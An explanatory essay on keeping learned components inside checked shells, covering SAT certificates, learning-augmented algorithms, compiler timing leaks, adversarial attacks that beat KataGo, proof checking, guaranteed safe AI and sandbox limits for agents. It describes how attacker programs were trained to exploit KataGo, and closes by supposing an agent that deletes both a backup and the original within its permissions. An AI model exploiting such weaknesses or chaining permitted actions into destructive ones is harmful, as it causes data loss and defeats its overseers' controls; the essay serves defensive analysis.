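The certificate for a forced mate is a tree of moves with a winning answer to every legal defence. A program can check it using only the rules of chess. If the defender always had 35 replies, a mate in 3 would have 35², or 1,225, lines, which a computer can check immediately. A mate in 10 would have 35⁹, or about 8 × 10¹³. Real mating attacks often leave the defender only a few replies, and with three replies each time, a mate in 10 would have 3⁹, or 19,683, lines.

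A short program can also check a tablebase that records the number of moves to mate, though it has to go through the whole table. If White is listed as mating in 5, White must have a move to a position where Black is listed as losing in 4. If Black is listed as losing in 4, every legal Black move must lead to a position where White mates in 4 or fewer, and at least one must lead to a mate in exactly 4. Without these move counts, two positions could each count as won only because the other did.

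An ordinary "best move" has no known short certificate. A proof that a move is best would have to show the result it guarantees against every defence and that no other move guarantees a better one. Even with perfect move ordering, alpha-beta search would have to examine about the square root of Shannon's 10¹²⁰ variations, or 10⁶⁰. An engine could record its much smaller search for another program to repeat. That would confirm that the engine had combined the network's scores correctly, but not that the scores were right.

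### What people still have to trust

With a certificate, people don't have to trust the solver, but they still have to trust the checker and the code that handles its input and output. In one of Philipp's tests, an altered version of the LRAT checker passed verification even though it printed "verified" whenever it rejected a proof. The mechanical proof of the checker had covered the checking but not the code that reported the result, and Philipp later extended that proof.

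| Answer | What the check establishes | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| SAT: "satisfiable" | The values make every clause true | A short program that reads the clauses and values |
| SAT: "unsatisfiable" | No values make every clause true | The proof checker, or the tools used to verify and compile it, and the code that reads the problem |
| Integer programming: "optimal" | The plan is valid and its bound is correct for the problem in the certificate | The VIPR checker, and the initial simplification unless it has its own certificate |
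| Program compiled by CompCert | The verified stages preserve the program's behavior | The tool that checked the proof, the formal descriptions of C and the processor, and the unverified stages |
| Function checked by Alive2 | The optimized function does nothing the original didn't allow, within Alive2's limits | Alive2, z3, the description of LLVM's intermediate code, and all other compiler stages, including inlining and register allocation |
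| Chess: forced mate or tablebase result | The result is correct under the rules | The checker's implementation of the rules |
| Chess: any other move | The move is legal | For its quality, the network and the search |

The last column lists the learned component only for ordinary chess moves. In the other rows, people also have to trust whoever translated the real problem into clauses, inequalities or source code. If an engineer leaves a condition out of a chip's description, the solver can produce a valid proof that doesn't apply to the actual chip.

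## How a confined component can still fail, and how to limit the damage

A certificate can confirm that a solver's answer is right, but the answer may come too late to be useful. A correctly compiled program can leak a secret key, and a legal chess move can lose the game. These failures can happen even when the classical shell has no bugs, because its guarantee doesn't cover time, secrecy or quality of play.

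### Answers that come too late

A bad branching rule can lengthen a solver's run from minutes to days, and a company that sends out its trucks at six in the morning can't use a plan that arrives at noon, even if the plan is optimal.

Researchers who study algorithms with predictions try to limit this kind of loss. They measure an algorithm by its competitive ratio, which is its cost divided by the lowest cost possible for someone who knew the future. *Algorithms with Predictions* (2020) calls an algorithm α-consistent if this ratio approaches α as the prediction error goes to 0, and β-robust if the ratio never exceeds β, however bad the predictions are. The robustness bound holds whatever model makes the predictions, so it still holds after the model is retrained.

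The standard example is ski rental. Skis cost 1 a day to rent and b to buy, and the skier doesn't know how many days x the trip will last. With hindsight, the best cost is the smaller of b and x. Suppose b is 10. A skier without a forecast can rent for nine days and buy on the tenth, which costs at most 19 and never more than 1.9 times the best cost.

Suppose a model predicts that the trip will last y days. The skier could trust it, buying on the first day if y is at least 10 and otherwise renting throughout. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (2024) proves that this costs at most |y − x| more than the best choice. But if the model predicts 5 days and the trip lasts 1,000, the skier pays 1,000 instead of 10.

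Under a rule by Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, the skier relies only partly on the forecast, to a degree set by a number λ between 0 and 1. The skier buys on day λb if the forecast is long (y ≥ b) and on day b/λ if it is short, rounding up in both cases. According to *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020), the rule is (1 + λ)-consistent and (1 + 1/λ)-robust. The table gives the ratios for b = 10.

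| Rule | Long forecast, correct | Long forecast, worst case | Short forecast, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the forecast | 1.0 | 10 | No limit |
| λ = 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| λ = 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Ignore the forecast | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

For example, if λ = 0.5 and the forecast is for a long trip, the skier rents for four days and buys on the fifth, paying 14 in total. That is 1.4 times the best possible cost if the trip lasts ten days or more. If the trip ends on the fifth day, renting throughout would have cost 5, so the ratio is 2.8.

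Some of this protection adds no cost when the forecast is right. Under the rule in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), a skier with a short forecast plans to buy on day 10. If the forecast is right, the trip ends before then and the skier pays the minimum. If it is wrong, the skier pays at most 1.9 times the minimum instead of 2.9 times. After a long forecast, protection does add cost even if the forecast is right. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) studies forecasts that give a probability for each trip length. It proves that any method with an extra cost of only about √b under a perfect forecast can have an extra cost of about b log b under a bad one. A skier who ignores the forecast never pays more than b − 1 extra.

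A solver's operator can get similar protection by running the hand-written branching rule as a fallback alongside the learned one and stopping both runs as soon as either finishes. Suppose the learned rule would need L seconds alone and the hand-written rule H seconds. If they take turns on one processor and the learned rule gets a share p of the time, the answer arrives after

min(L / p, H / (1 − p)) seconds

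The next table assumes that the hand-written rule needs 1,000 seconds.

| Learned rule's share | Seconds if the learned rule needs 100 | Seconds if the learned rule needs 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100,000 |
| Three quarters | 133 | 4,000 |
| Half | 200 | 2,000 |
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When the two runs get equal shares of one processor's time, finding the answer never takes more than twice as long as with the better rule alone. On two processors, it takes no longer than with the better rule but uses twice as much computation. In practice, both setups are a little slower than this because the two runs compete for memory.

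This works because both solvers are sound, so the first answer is as good as the second would have been. A second run also protects against bad luck. On the integer program where 11 of 100 SCIP runs reached the four-hour limit, two independent runs would both reach it only about 1% of the time. Similarly, a compiler can reduce code size by compiling each module with both policies and keeping the smaller result, which roughly doubles compile time.

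A fallback limits the loss only relative to the hand-written rule. If that rule needs nine hours, running it alongside the learned one doesn't guarantee an answer within eight. An operator with a fixed deadline has to accept the best plan found so far, with its bound, or, from a SAT solver, an answer of "unknown".

Operators can easily notice slow answers if they record running times and unfinished problems. If they run both rules, they can also track how often the fallback finishes first. If that rises from 10% to 40% of problems, the learned rule probably no longer suits the new problems, and the operator can retrain it or turn it off. Compiler engineers can return to an earlier policy, as in MLGO's rollback procedure.

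### Compiled programs that leak secrets

A compiler's guarantee covers a program's results, but programmers sometimes rely on other properties, such as how long a calculation takes. In *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, D'Silva, Payer and Song (2015) named cases where an optimization preserves what the program computes but breaks a security guarantee in the source code. They found such cases even among standard optimizations with formal proofs of correctness.

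Cryptographic code is a good example. If a program takes slightly longer when a bit of the secret key is 1, an attacker who times it often enough may be able to work out the key. Programmers therefore write constant-time code, whose running time doesn't depend on the secret. Suppose the program has to select a if the secret bit s is 1 and b if it is 0. An ordinary "if" could take a different amount of time in each case, so the programmer writes:

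m = −s

result = (a AND m) OR (b AND NOT m)

In binary, m is all ones if s is 1 and all zeros if s is 0. With a = 12 and b = 5, the result is therefore 12 or 5, and the processor runs the same instructions either way.

A compiler may recognize that these lines select a or b, and replace them with a jump that depends on the secret bit s. The result is the same for every input, so a tool like Alive2, which compares results, would accept the change. But the running time can now reveal s.

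This happens in real software. *Breaking Bad* (2024) tested eight cryptographic libraries on six processor architectures in 44,604 experiments, using 22 versions of two compilers and seven optimization levels. Compilers had introduced timing leaks into several libraries written to prevent them. The researchers traced some of the leaks to specific LLVM passes and concluded that defensive programming against timing leaks is fragile with modern compilers.

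A learned policy can create the conditions for a jump, though it doesn't write the jump itself. Inlining the selection code into its caller may let the compiler determine that s is always 0 or 1, which makes the pattern easier to recognize. Inlining can also affect code that erases a secret from memory after use, an example Xu, Lu and colleagues use in *Silent Bugs Matter* to illustrate the gap. If the compiler can't analyze the erasing function, it has to keep the call. After inlining, it may detect that the program never reads that memory again and remove the erasure as useless work. An eviction policy can cause a different leak by sending a key from a register to main memory, which leaves a copy that the programmer didn't know about and won't erase.

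Learned policies pose these dangers in principle, but it is unclear whether one has ever caused such a leak. *Breaking Bad* tested off-the-shelf compilers, and LLVM's learned policies are off by default. Hand-written rules can cause leaks too, but retraining a policy could introduce one in a file that nobody has edited. Training does not penalize such leaks, because it scores the policy on code size or speed, not secrecy.

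The operator gets no warning of a leak, since the program passes its tests and may even run faster. Finding one requires checking the machine code for jumps and memory addresses that depend on secrets, or timing the program with different secrets. These checks belong in the release process and need repeating whenever the compiler or its policy changes. For the few functions that handle keys, developers can also write the machine instructions by hand. Marking a function "no inline" protects it less, because the compiler can still add a jump that depends on a secret inside the function.

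The problem given to a solver may also omit an important property. For example, two delivery plans may cost the same even though one gives every night shift to the same driver. Without a fairness constraint, the branching rule may determine which plan the company gets. Adding the constraint fixes this, but someone first has to notice that it is missing.

### Positions that an opponent can exploit

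More search doesn't always correct a network's error, as the chess fortresses showed, and an opponent who knows about such an error can steer the game towards it. The best evidence of how much damage this can do comes from Go, where players take turns placing stones to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a tree search. The network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the search repeatedly follows promising lines and updates the estimates from the positions it reaches. The amount of search per move is measured in visits, which is roughly the number of positions examined.

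Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program specifically to beat KataGo:

1. The attacker plays against a copy of KataGo that doesn't change, and learns only from its own moves.
2. When its search reaches KataGo's turn, it asks KataGo's network what KataGo would play. It can query the network on any position but can't see the weights.
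3. It starts against an early, weak version of KataGo. As it begins to win, it moves on to later versions and then to versions that search more.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It left a few stones in an area that KataGo treated as its own. Under the rules in use, the area didn't count for KataGo while those stones were there. The researchers added a hand-written rule that allowed KataGo to pass only when further moves couldn't change the result. The attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games, and KataGo played about as well as before.

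The researchers then trained a new attacker against the repaired program, using 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The new attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. The table gives the attacker's results against KataGo without the passing rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
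| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, about 2,400 times as many, one move takes more than an hour on a fast home computer. The extra search helped, but KataGo still lost most of its games.

For most of a typical game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 99%, and it often collapsed only one move before the capture. The network overrated the ring in one position after another, so the search mostly replaced one wrong estimate with another until it reached the capture.

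The attacker is weak enough at Go that human amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, including one in which KataGo started with a nine-stone advantage. By contrast, when the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 without such a trick, Shin started with a two-stone advantage, according to the Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026).

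In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and Wu (2022) attacked KataGo in another way, by adding one or two meaningless stones to positions. In 58% of the games tested, they found a position where two such stones made KataGo, searching with 50 simulations, play a losing move. Wang and colleagues object that the attack isn't realistic, because an opponent who could choose KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win.

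### Defences against the Go attacks

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training games in December 2022. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training against the new networks it could beat them again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The other used a new Go program built around a transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of network.

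| Defence | Visits per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Added ring positions, May 2023 network | 4,096 | 47% |
| Added ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

More search still helped in some cases. The attacker that won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*. Another attacker exploited a different weakness in that network. It captured two stones without giving anything up, then used a rule against repeating positions to save a group that had seemed lost. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits but did much worse against longer searches.

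After nine rounds of training, KataGo could beat the earlier attackers almost every time. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used for the defended program, still won 81% of its games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that KataGo is easy to defend against a known attack but not against new ones. The rings in the attacks differed in size and in the stones inside them. These differences mattered little to human players, but KataGo did not generalize reliably from one kind of ring to another. Training on many more attacks might eventually fix this, but the main obstacle is finding them, which took 18 times as much computation as training the defence.

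KataGo has since released its own transformer networks, which give stronger analysis at about the same speed, according to the Go analysis website AI Sensei. The earlier result gives little reason to think that transformers will remove the weakness by themselves.

### What is known about chess

There seems to be no published chess equivalent of the KataGo attack, in which researchers train a program to beat one particular engine. The closest tests look for positions where an engine's evaluations contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* ran such tests on Stockfish and on Leela, which uses the same general kind of search as KataGo. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%, but the move it recommended let White force mate, and after that move its estimate fell to 0.

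Leela's scores for rotated or reflected versions of the same board differed by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 to +1, in only 0.09% of cases. Searching eight times as much reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. But an evolutionary search for bad positions found up to nine times as many large failures as random generation did. Testing on random positions can therefore greatly understate how many failures a determined opponent could find.

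Stockfish's contradictions appear less serious. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues repeated an earlier test of this kind with deeper searches and positions from real games, and found far fewer differences between equivalent positions. In a sample of 200 positions, the differences always disappeared once the search was deep enough. Most of them came from the order in which Stockfish considered moves, which changes when the board is reflected, rather than from a bug.

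However, the scores for two versions of a position can agree and both be wrong. Stockfish could misjudge a fortress and its mirror image by the same amount. These tests can't detect errors that stay the same throughout a line, which is the kind that made KataGo vulnerable.

Ordinary training can leave such errors in place, because an engine playing itself tends to avoid the positions where they matter. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a training method that includes more of these positions in the training games, so that the next network can learn from them. In one example, the network scored a position at 0.004, almost even, while search scored it at −0.82, close to a loss. The method can find only errors that search reveals, so it may miss fortresses.

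The Go results are a warning for chess because Go and chess programs both choose moves by comparing learned scores, and the opponent helps decide which positions arise. They don't show that Stockfish has an equally serious weakness, because Stockfish searches differently and chess has no close equivalent of capturing a huge ring of stones.

In SAT branching, by contrast, the network's output never becomes part of the answer. Someone who knew the network's weaknesses could still design problems that lead it to choose bad variables, wasting computing time and overloading an online service. Running a hand-written branching rule alongside the learned one would limit the damage.

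A chess or Go program has no equally simple fallback, because when two engines recommend different moves, neither can usually prove that its move is better. But a large disagreement between engines with different networks is a useful warning, as is a score that suddenly collapses or stays high for many moves without progress. A collapse may come too late to save the game, so people who use an engine for analysis should compare engines before relying on a surprising score.

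Developers can sometimes fix a weakness completely with a hand-written rule, as with KataGo's early passing. If they can't describe the dangerous positions precisely enough for a rule, they can add examples to the training data, then train a new attacker against the retrained program to check whether the weakness is gone.

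## Judging whether the same confinement can work for general learned systems

Compilers and solvers could take in learned components without losing their guarantees because the decisions they handed over met four conditions:

- Every available choice is acceptable. The shell offers only options that leave the guarantee intact, such as inlining a call or leaving it alone.
- The output is narrow. The component returns a number, a yes or no, or one item from a list, and the shell can check it immediately.
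- A formal rule defines correct answers. For example, a SAT solver's values must make every clause true.
- The aim is measurable. A computer can count bytes, seconds or solved problems without asking a person.

The measurable aim lets engineers train the component and check whether it helps, while the other conditions protect the guarantee. Stockfish's network meets them only partly, because the rules of chess determine which moves are legal but not which ones are good. The same conditions help to judge how much protection remains in systems that leave more of the work to a network or have no fixed list of choices.

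### Leela Chess Zero

Leela's network scores positions, as Stockfish's does, but it also gives each legal move a probability that reflects how promising the move looks. Its hand-written search uses both outputs. In the form that AlphaZero made famous, the search repeats these steps:

1. Start from the current position and follow moves down the tree, each time taking the move with the highest value of

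   Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

2. On reaching a position that isn't in the tree yet, run the network on it. If the game is over there, use the actual result instead.
3. Pass the score back and update the averages along the line.

Q is the average score of the lines that began with the move, P is the probability the network gives it, and n is the number of times the search has tried it. N is the total number of tries across all moves in that position, and c is a constant. When time runs out, the engine plays the move it has tried most often.

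Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 tries. Move A has a probability of 0.60, an average score of 0.10 and 80 tries, so its value is 0.10 + 0.60 × 10 / 81, or about 0.17. Move B has a probability of 0.10, an average score of 0.05 and 4 tries, so its value is 0.05 + 0.10 × 10 / 5 = 0.25. The search tries B next, although B has the lower average score. If the network had given B a probability of 0.01, B's value would be 0.07 and the search would stay with A. A network that gives a strong move too low a probability can therefore keep the search away from it for a long time.

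In Leela, the shell guarantees about as much as it does in Stockfish, though the network influences more directly where the search looks. Leela is somewhat weaker than Stockfish. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Leela's rating on a computer chess list in April 2026 as 3,444 and Stockfish's as 3,652. With that gap, Stockfish should score about 77% of the points in games between them.

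### Chess without search

Some networks play chess well without search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16 to score every legal move in every position from 10 million online games, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. The resulting 15.3 billion scores would have taken one computer about 24 years to produce. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these scores. To choose a move, the program lists the legal moves, runs the network on each and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

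The table gives ratings from a tournament among the programs. AlphaZero and Leela used 400 rounds of search per move when searching.

| Program | Playing the network's most probable move | Playing the move the network scores highest | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| The 270-million-weight transformer | – | 2,299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | – | – | 2,935 |

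Leela's rating was 440 points higher with search than in its better result without search. The transformer was rated 636 points below Stockfish, so it would score only about 2.5% of the available game points against it. On Lichess, the transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against people but only 2,299 against other programs. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that programs punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

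*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies Leela's BT4, a newer network that also plays at grandmaster strength using only its move probabilities. BT4 won all five games against a human player rated above 2,100.

Without the search, the shell could no longer prove a forced mate. The transformer's training data gave every forced mate a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or ten, so the program could start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move and eventually draw or lose a won game. It also received no record of earlier positions, so it couldn't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw.

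Ruoss and colleagues repaired both faults with hand-written code. If a move would complete a threefold repetition, the program sets that move's chance of winning to 50%. If the network scores all of its top five moves above 99%, the program uses Stockfish to confirm this, then plays the one Stockfish rates highest. The grandmaster rating therefore measures the network combined with this small amount of code and occasional help from Stockfish's search.

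The moves were legal only because the program chose from a list of legal moves. A language model that writes its moves as text has no such list unless someone adds one. Ruoss and colleagues left GPT-4 out of their comparison because an earlier test had found that it struggled to finish a game without an illegal move. A shell could reject illegal moves, but it would need to implement the rules of chess.

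### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that plays well without a search program might still look ahead internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examined one of Leela's networks on tactical puzzles that are hard to solve without considering later moves. The researchers used activation patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record its internal numbers for each square.
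2. Run it on an altered version of the puzzle and record them again.
3. Repeat the original run, but replace the numbers for one square with those from the altered version.
4. Measure how much the probability of the correct first move falls.

Replacing the numbers for the square where a later move would land had an unusually large effect. Suppose White's best line sends a knight to g6 and, a move later, a rook to h4. Replacing the numbers for h4 can then change the move the network plays now. The researchers also found a single connection that carried information between such squares, and removing it made the network much less likely to find the right move.

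They tested only one line of play at a time, so they couldn't tell whether the network compared several lines, which they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that it considers more than one line and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Its look-ahead varies a lot from position to position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences can override the look-ahead, so a network that has found the right line may still play a different move.

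Switching off the search program therefore doesn't remove all planning from a chess engine. When the search is on, its tree doesn't fully record how the engine reached its move, because some of the calculation happens inside the network. The network's look-ahead is limited to a fixed amount of computation, since BT4 passes each position through 15 layers, while a search program can run for hours. The engine is still guaranteed to play only legal moves.

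### Proofs that a small program checks

Machine-checked mathematics is the best case for giving a general model more freedom. A language model can write a proof of any length in any style, and a proof checker then checks whether it is valid. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof writing one of the best uses for language models because if they write nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

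In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines in the language Lean, including proofs of 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody has to read the whole proof to trust the result. The theorem's statement fits on one line: if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Anthropic compared Claude's version of this line with the one already in Lean's main mathematics library, and ran the proof through a second, independent checker.

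A 13-million-line proof isn't a narrow output, and most texts that a model could write in Lean are not valid proofs, so neither condition on the choices holds. The formal rule makes up for this because the checker rejects every invalid proof afterwards, as with a solver that writes certificates. This works only where someone can state exactly what counts as correct.

Specifying what software should do is harder than stating Fermat's theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs that Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a library on random inputs to check for crashes. Claude turned these tests into proofs covering every input up to a certain size. The limit was 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details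 Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The number of possible inputs below that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

The proofs are about the compiled program rather than its source code, so they cover everything the compiler did, including inlining and register allocation, which Alive2 can't check. If a learned policy triggered a compiler bug that could make one of these programs crash, the proof for that program would fail.

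Each proof shows that a test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover 239 entry points, in single-threaded programs running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They don't rule out all bugs, since an image library could pass even if it turned every picture upside down or rejected every file it received.

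### Why the specification becomes the weak point

Once a checker has verified the proof, any remaining mistakes are most likely to be in the specification, the formal statement of what the program should do. A sorting program is a simple example.

| What the specification requires of the result | A program that meets it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | One that returns the list unchanged |
| The numbers are in ascending order | One that always returns an empty list |
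| The numbers are in ascending order, and each appears as often as in the original list | Only a program that really sorts |

A checker would accept a correct proof for any of these programs. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) therefore separates three questions about a proof written by a language model: whether the verifier accepts it, whether it refers to a specification at all, and whether that specification means what people wanted. The paper proposes an automatic test for the second question, which requires at least one of the program's guarantees about its result to use a definition from a separate specification file. This test would catch the missing requirement in the table's first row, but not a definition called "sorted" that is true of every list.

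A specification can also leave out inputs that the task allows. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for generating verified code, describes a language model that required a number k to be smaller than the number of distinct values in a list, although the task also allowed the two to be equal. For a list with three distinct values, a proof based on the model's version would not cover k = 3, so the program could do anything in that case.

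A partly verified system can also fail in its unverified code. lean-zip, a compression library in Lean, has proofs about its compression and decompression but none about the code that reads a ZIP file's header. That code read a size from an untrusted file and reserved that much memory without checking the number.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that a proof covers all cases, so one mistake in a definition or in the model of the machine can undo it. Proofs about compiled programs remove the need to trust a model of the programming language, but people still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux. Keles wants people to name the properties they have verified instead of calling software "formally verified". Claude wrote a billion lines of proof for the 123 libraries, and reviewers have far less time for each specification than they had when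 a single verified program took experts years.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof to AI systems that act in the physical world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of methods with three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
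- A verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Their main reason is that tests can miss serious failures. If a car drives a million miles without an accident, they write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But this is weak evidence, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of passing the test. The estimate also holds only if conditions stay the same, and other drivers might behave more aggressively once they are used to driverless cars.

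A SAT solver needs no world model because its guarantee relates its output only to its input. Guaranteeing that an action will not hurt anyone does require a world model, which describes how the action leads to its consequences. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they could provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom, models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. Specifications that hold in every possible world rank highest, and they need no model.

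The world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe according to the model will stay safe for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For 10,000 steps, this is 99% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in ten thousand. A system that runs for a long time therefore needs an extremely reliable model for the guarantee to be useful.

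### Shields for learned controllers

A runtime shield is a small, practical form of the same idea. It is hand-written code that checks each action a learned controller proposes and replaces unsafe ones. Suppose a learned controller drives a warehouse robot and chooses an acceleration every tenth of a second. A robot moving at speed v and braking with constant deceleration a needs a distance of v² / (2a) to stop. The shield allows an action only if the robot could still stop in time afterwards.

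The table shows a robot moving at 2 metres per second, 1.3 metres from a shelf, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second.

| Proposed action | Distance left after 0.1 seconds, metres | Distance then needed to stop, metres | Shield's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up by 1 metre per second each second | 1.095 | 1.103 | Brakes instead |
| Keep the same speed | 1.100 | 1.000 | Allows it |
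| Brake | 1.110 | 0.810 | Allows it |

If the robot can stop in time now, it can still stop in time after a tenth of a second of braking. Braking is therefore always available, and by induction the robot never hits the shelf, however badly the controller chooses. This setup meets all four conditions: every remaining choice is acceptable, the output is one number, the distance rule is formal, and the warehouse can count deliveries.

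The proof assumes that the sensors measure the distance correctly and that the brakes work as described. On a wet floor where the brakes slow the robot by only 1.5 metres per second each second, the robot would need 1.33 metres to stop and would hit the shelf. The engineers can avoid this by basing the proof on the weakest braking they expect on any floor, which makes the robot more cautious everywhere.

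They can treat people the same way. Nobody can predict exactly where a worker will walk, but the shield can assume that anyone might walk in any direction at up to 1.5 metres per second. The robot takes 1 second to stop from 2 metres per second. In that time it travels 1 metre and a worker could walk 1.5 metres towards it, so it must keep 2.5 metres away. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for human behavior in general, describing everything people might do and requiring the system to be safe in every case. They note that engineers already routinely write such specifications for collision avoidance and for keeping drones within a safe region.

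### Whether the world can be modelled well enough

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) doubts that the same confinement can work for general AI. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used testing library, and supports formal verification as one method among several. The main objection is that even with a proof based on a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

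One of the examples is a proposal to require proof that whatever a DNA synthesis machine makes is safe for people. Such a proof would need a model of what any sequence might do in a human body, whereas the robot's shield needs a few facts about brakes and distances. Biologists don't know what much of human RNA does, and Hatfield-Dodds compares requiring the proof to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

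The other technical objection is that the network itself is hard to verify. Even a small language model has billions of weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. It also computes with rounded numbers, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic would describe a different program. These problems matter less if the verifier checks each output instead of the weights, as a shield does and as the definition of guaranteed safe AI allows.

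Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and gave three replies. First, a world model can include uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. Second, an AI system could carry out a complicated, dangerous plan only if it could predict the world reliably, so if such systems are possible, accurate world models must be too. Third, every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

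Stating the uncertainty keeps a guarantee accurate, but the guarantee may then be too weak to use. The argument from dangerous plans has a gap, because someone who wants to cause harm needs to predict only one way that works, while a verifier has to cover every way that harm could come about. A capable AI system's predictions might also exist only inside a network that nobody can audit, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank such models low. Their point about assumptions is sound, but it is a better reason to write assumptions down than to expect a proof.

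Research since then has started on narrower problems. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents build a simplified symbolic version of their learned model that a verifier can analyze, and cites methods for measuring how much the two models differ. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and warns that accurate predictions don't make a system safe. Errors can also come from how the system senses, remembers, evaluates plans or carries them out.

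### Agents that write, run code and use the internet

A general agent based on a language model fails most of the test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens, and no shell can list the acceptable ones. A formal rule exists for some tasks, such as writing a proof, but not for most. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person and the world. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" is harmful doesn't help much, because nobody can reliably read beliefs out of a network.

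Parts of an agent's work can still have a shell.

| What the agent does | What a shell can enforce | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Runs code | Access to one folder, no network, a time limit | Whether the code does what the user wanted |
| Makes payments | Approved recipients and at most $100 a day | Whether the purchases are sensible |
| Sends email | Approved addresses | Whether the message is true or appropriate |
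| Writes a proof | Acceptance by a checker | Whether the theorem is the one people need |

These limits hold whatever the model does, and the worst-case test used for compilers and solvers shows how much protection they give. An agent that always made the most harmful payments could waste at most $36,500 a year. The worst permitted email might ruin a business relationship, and a list of approved addresses would not prevent that.

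Actions that are harmless one at a time can also do damage together, as restarts can in a SAT solver. An agent may have permission to delete a backup because the original exists, and permission to overwrite the original because a backup exists. If it does both, the data is lost. The solver's designers could prove a rule that covers whole runs because they knew everything a solver can do, but an agent on the internet can affect programs and people that its shell does not model.

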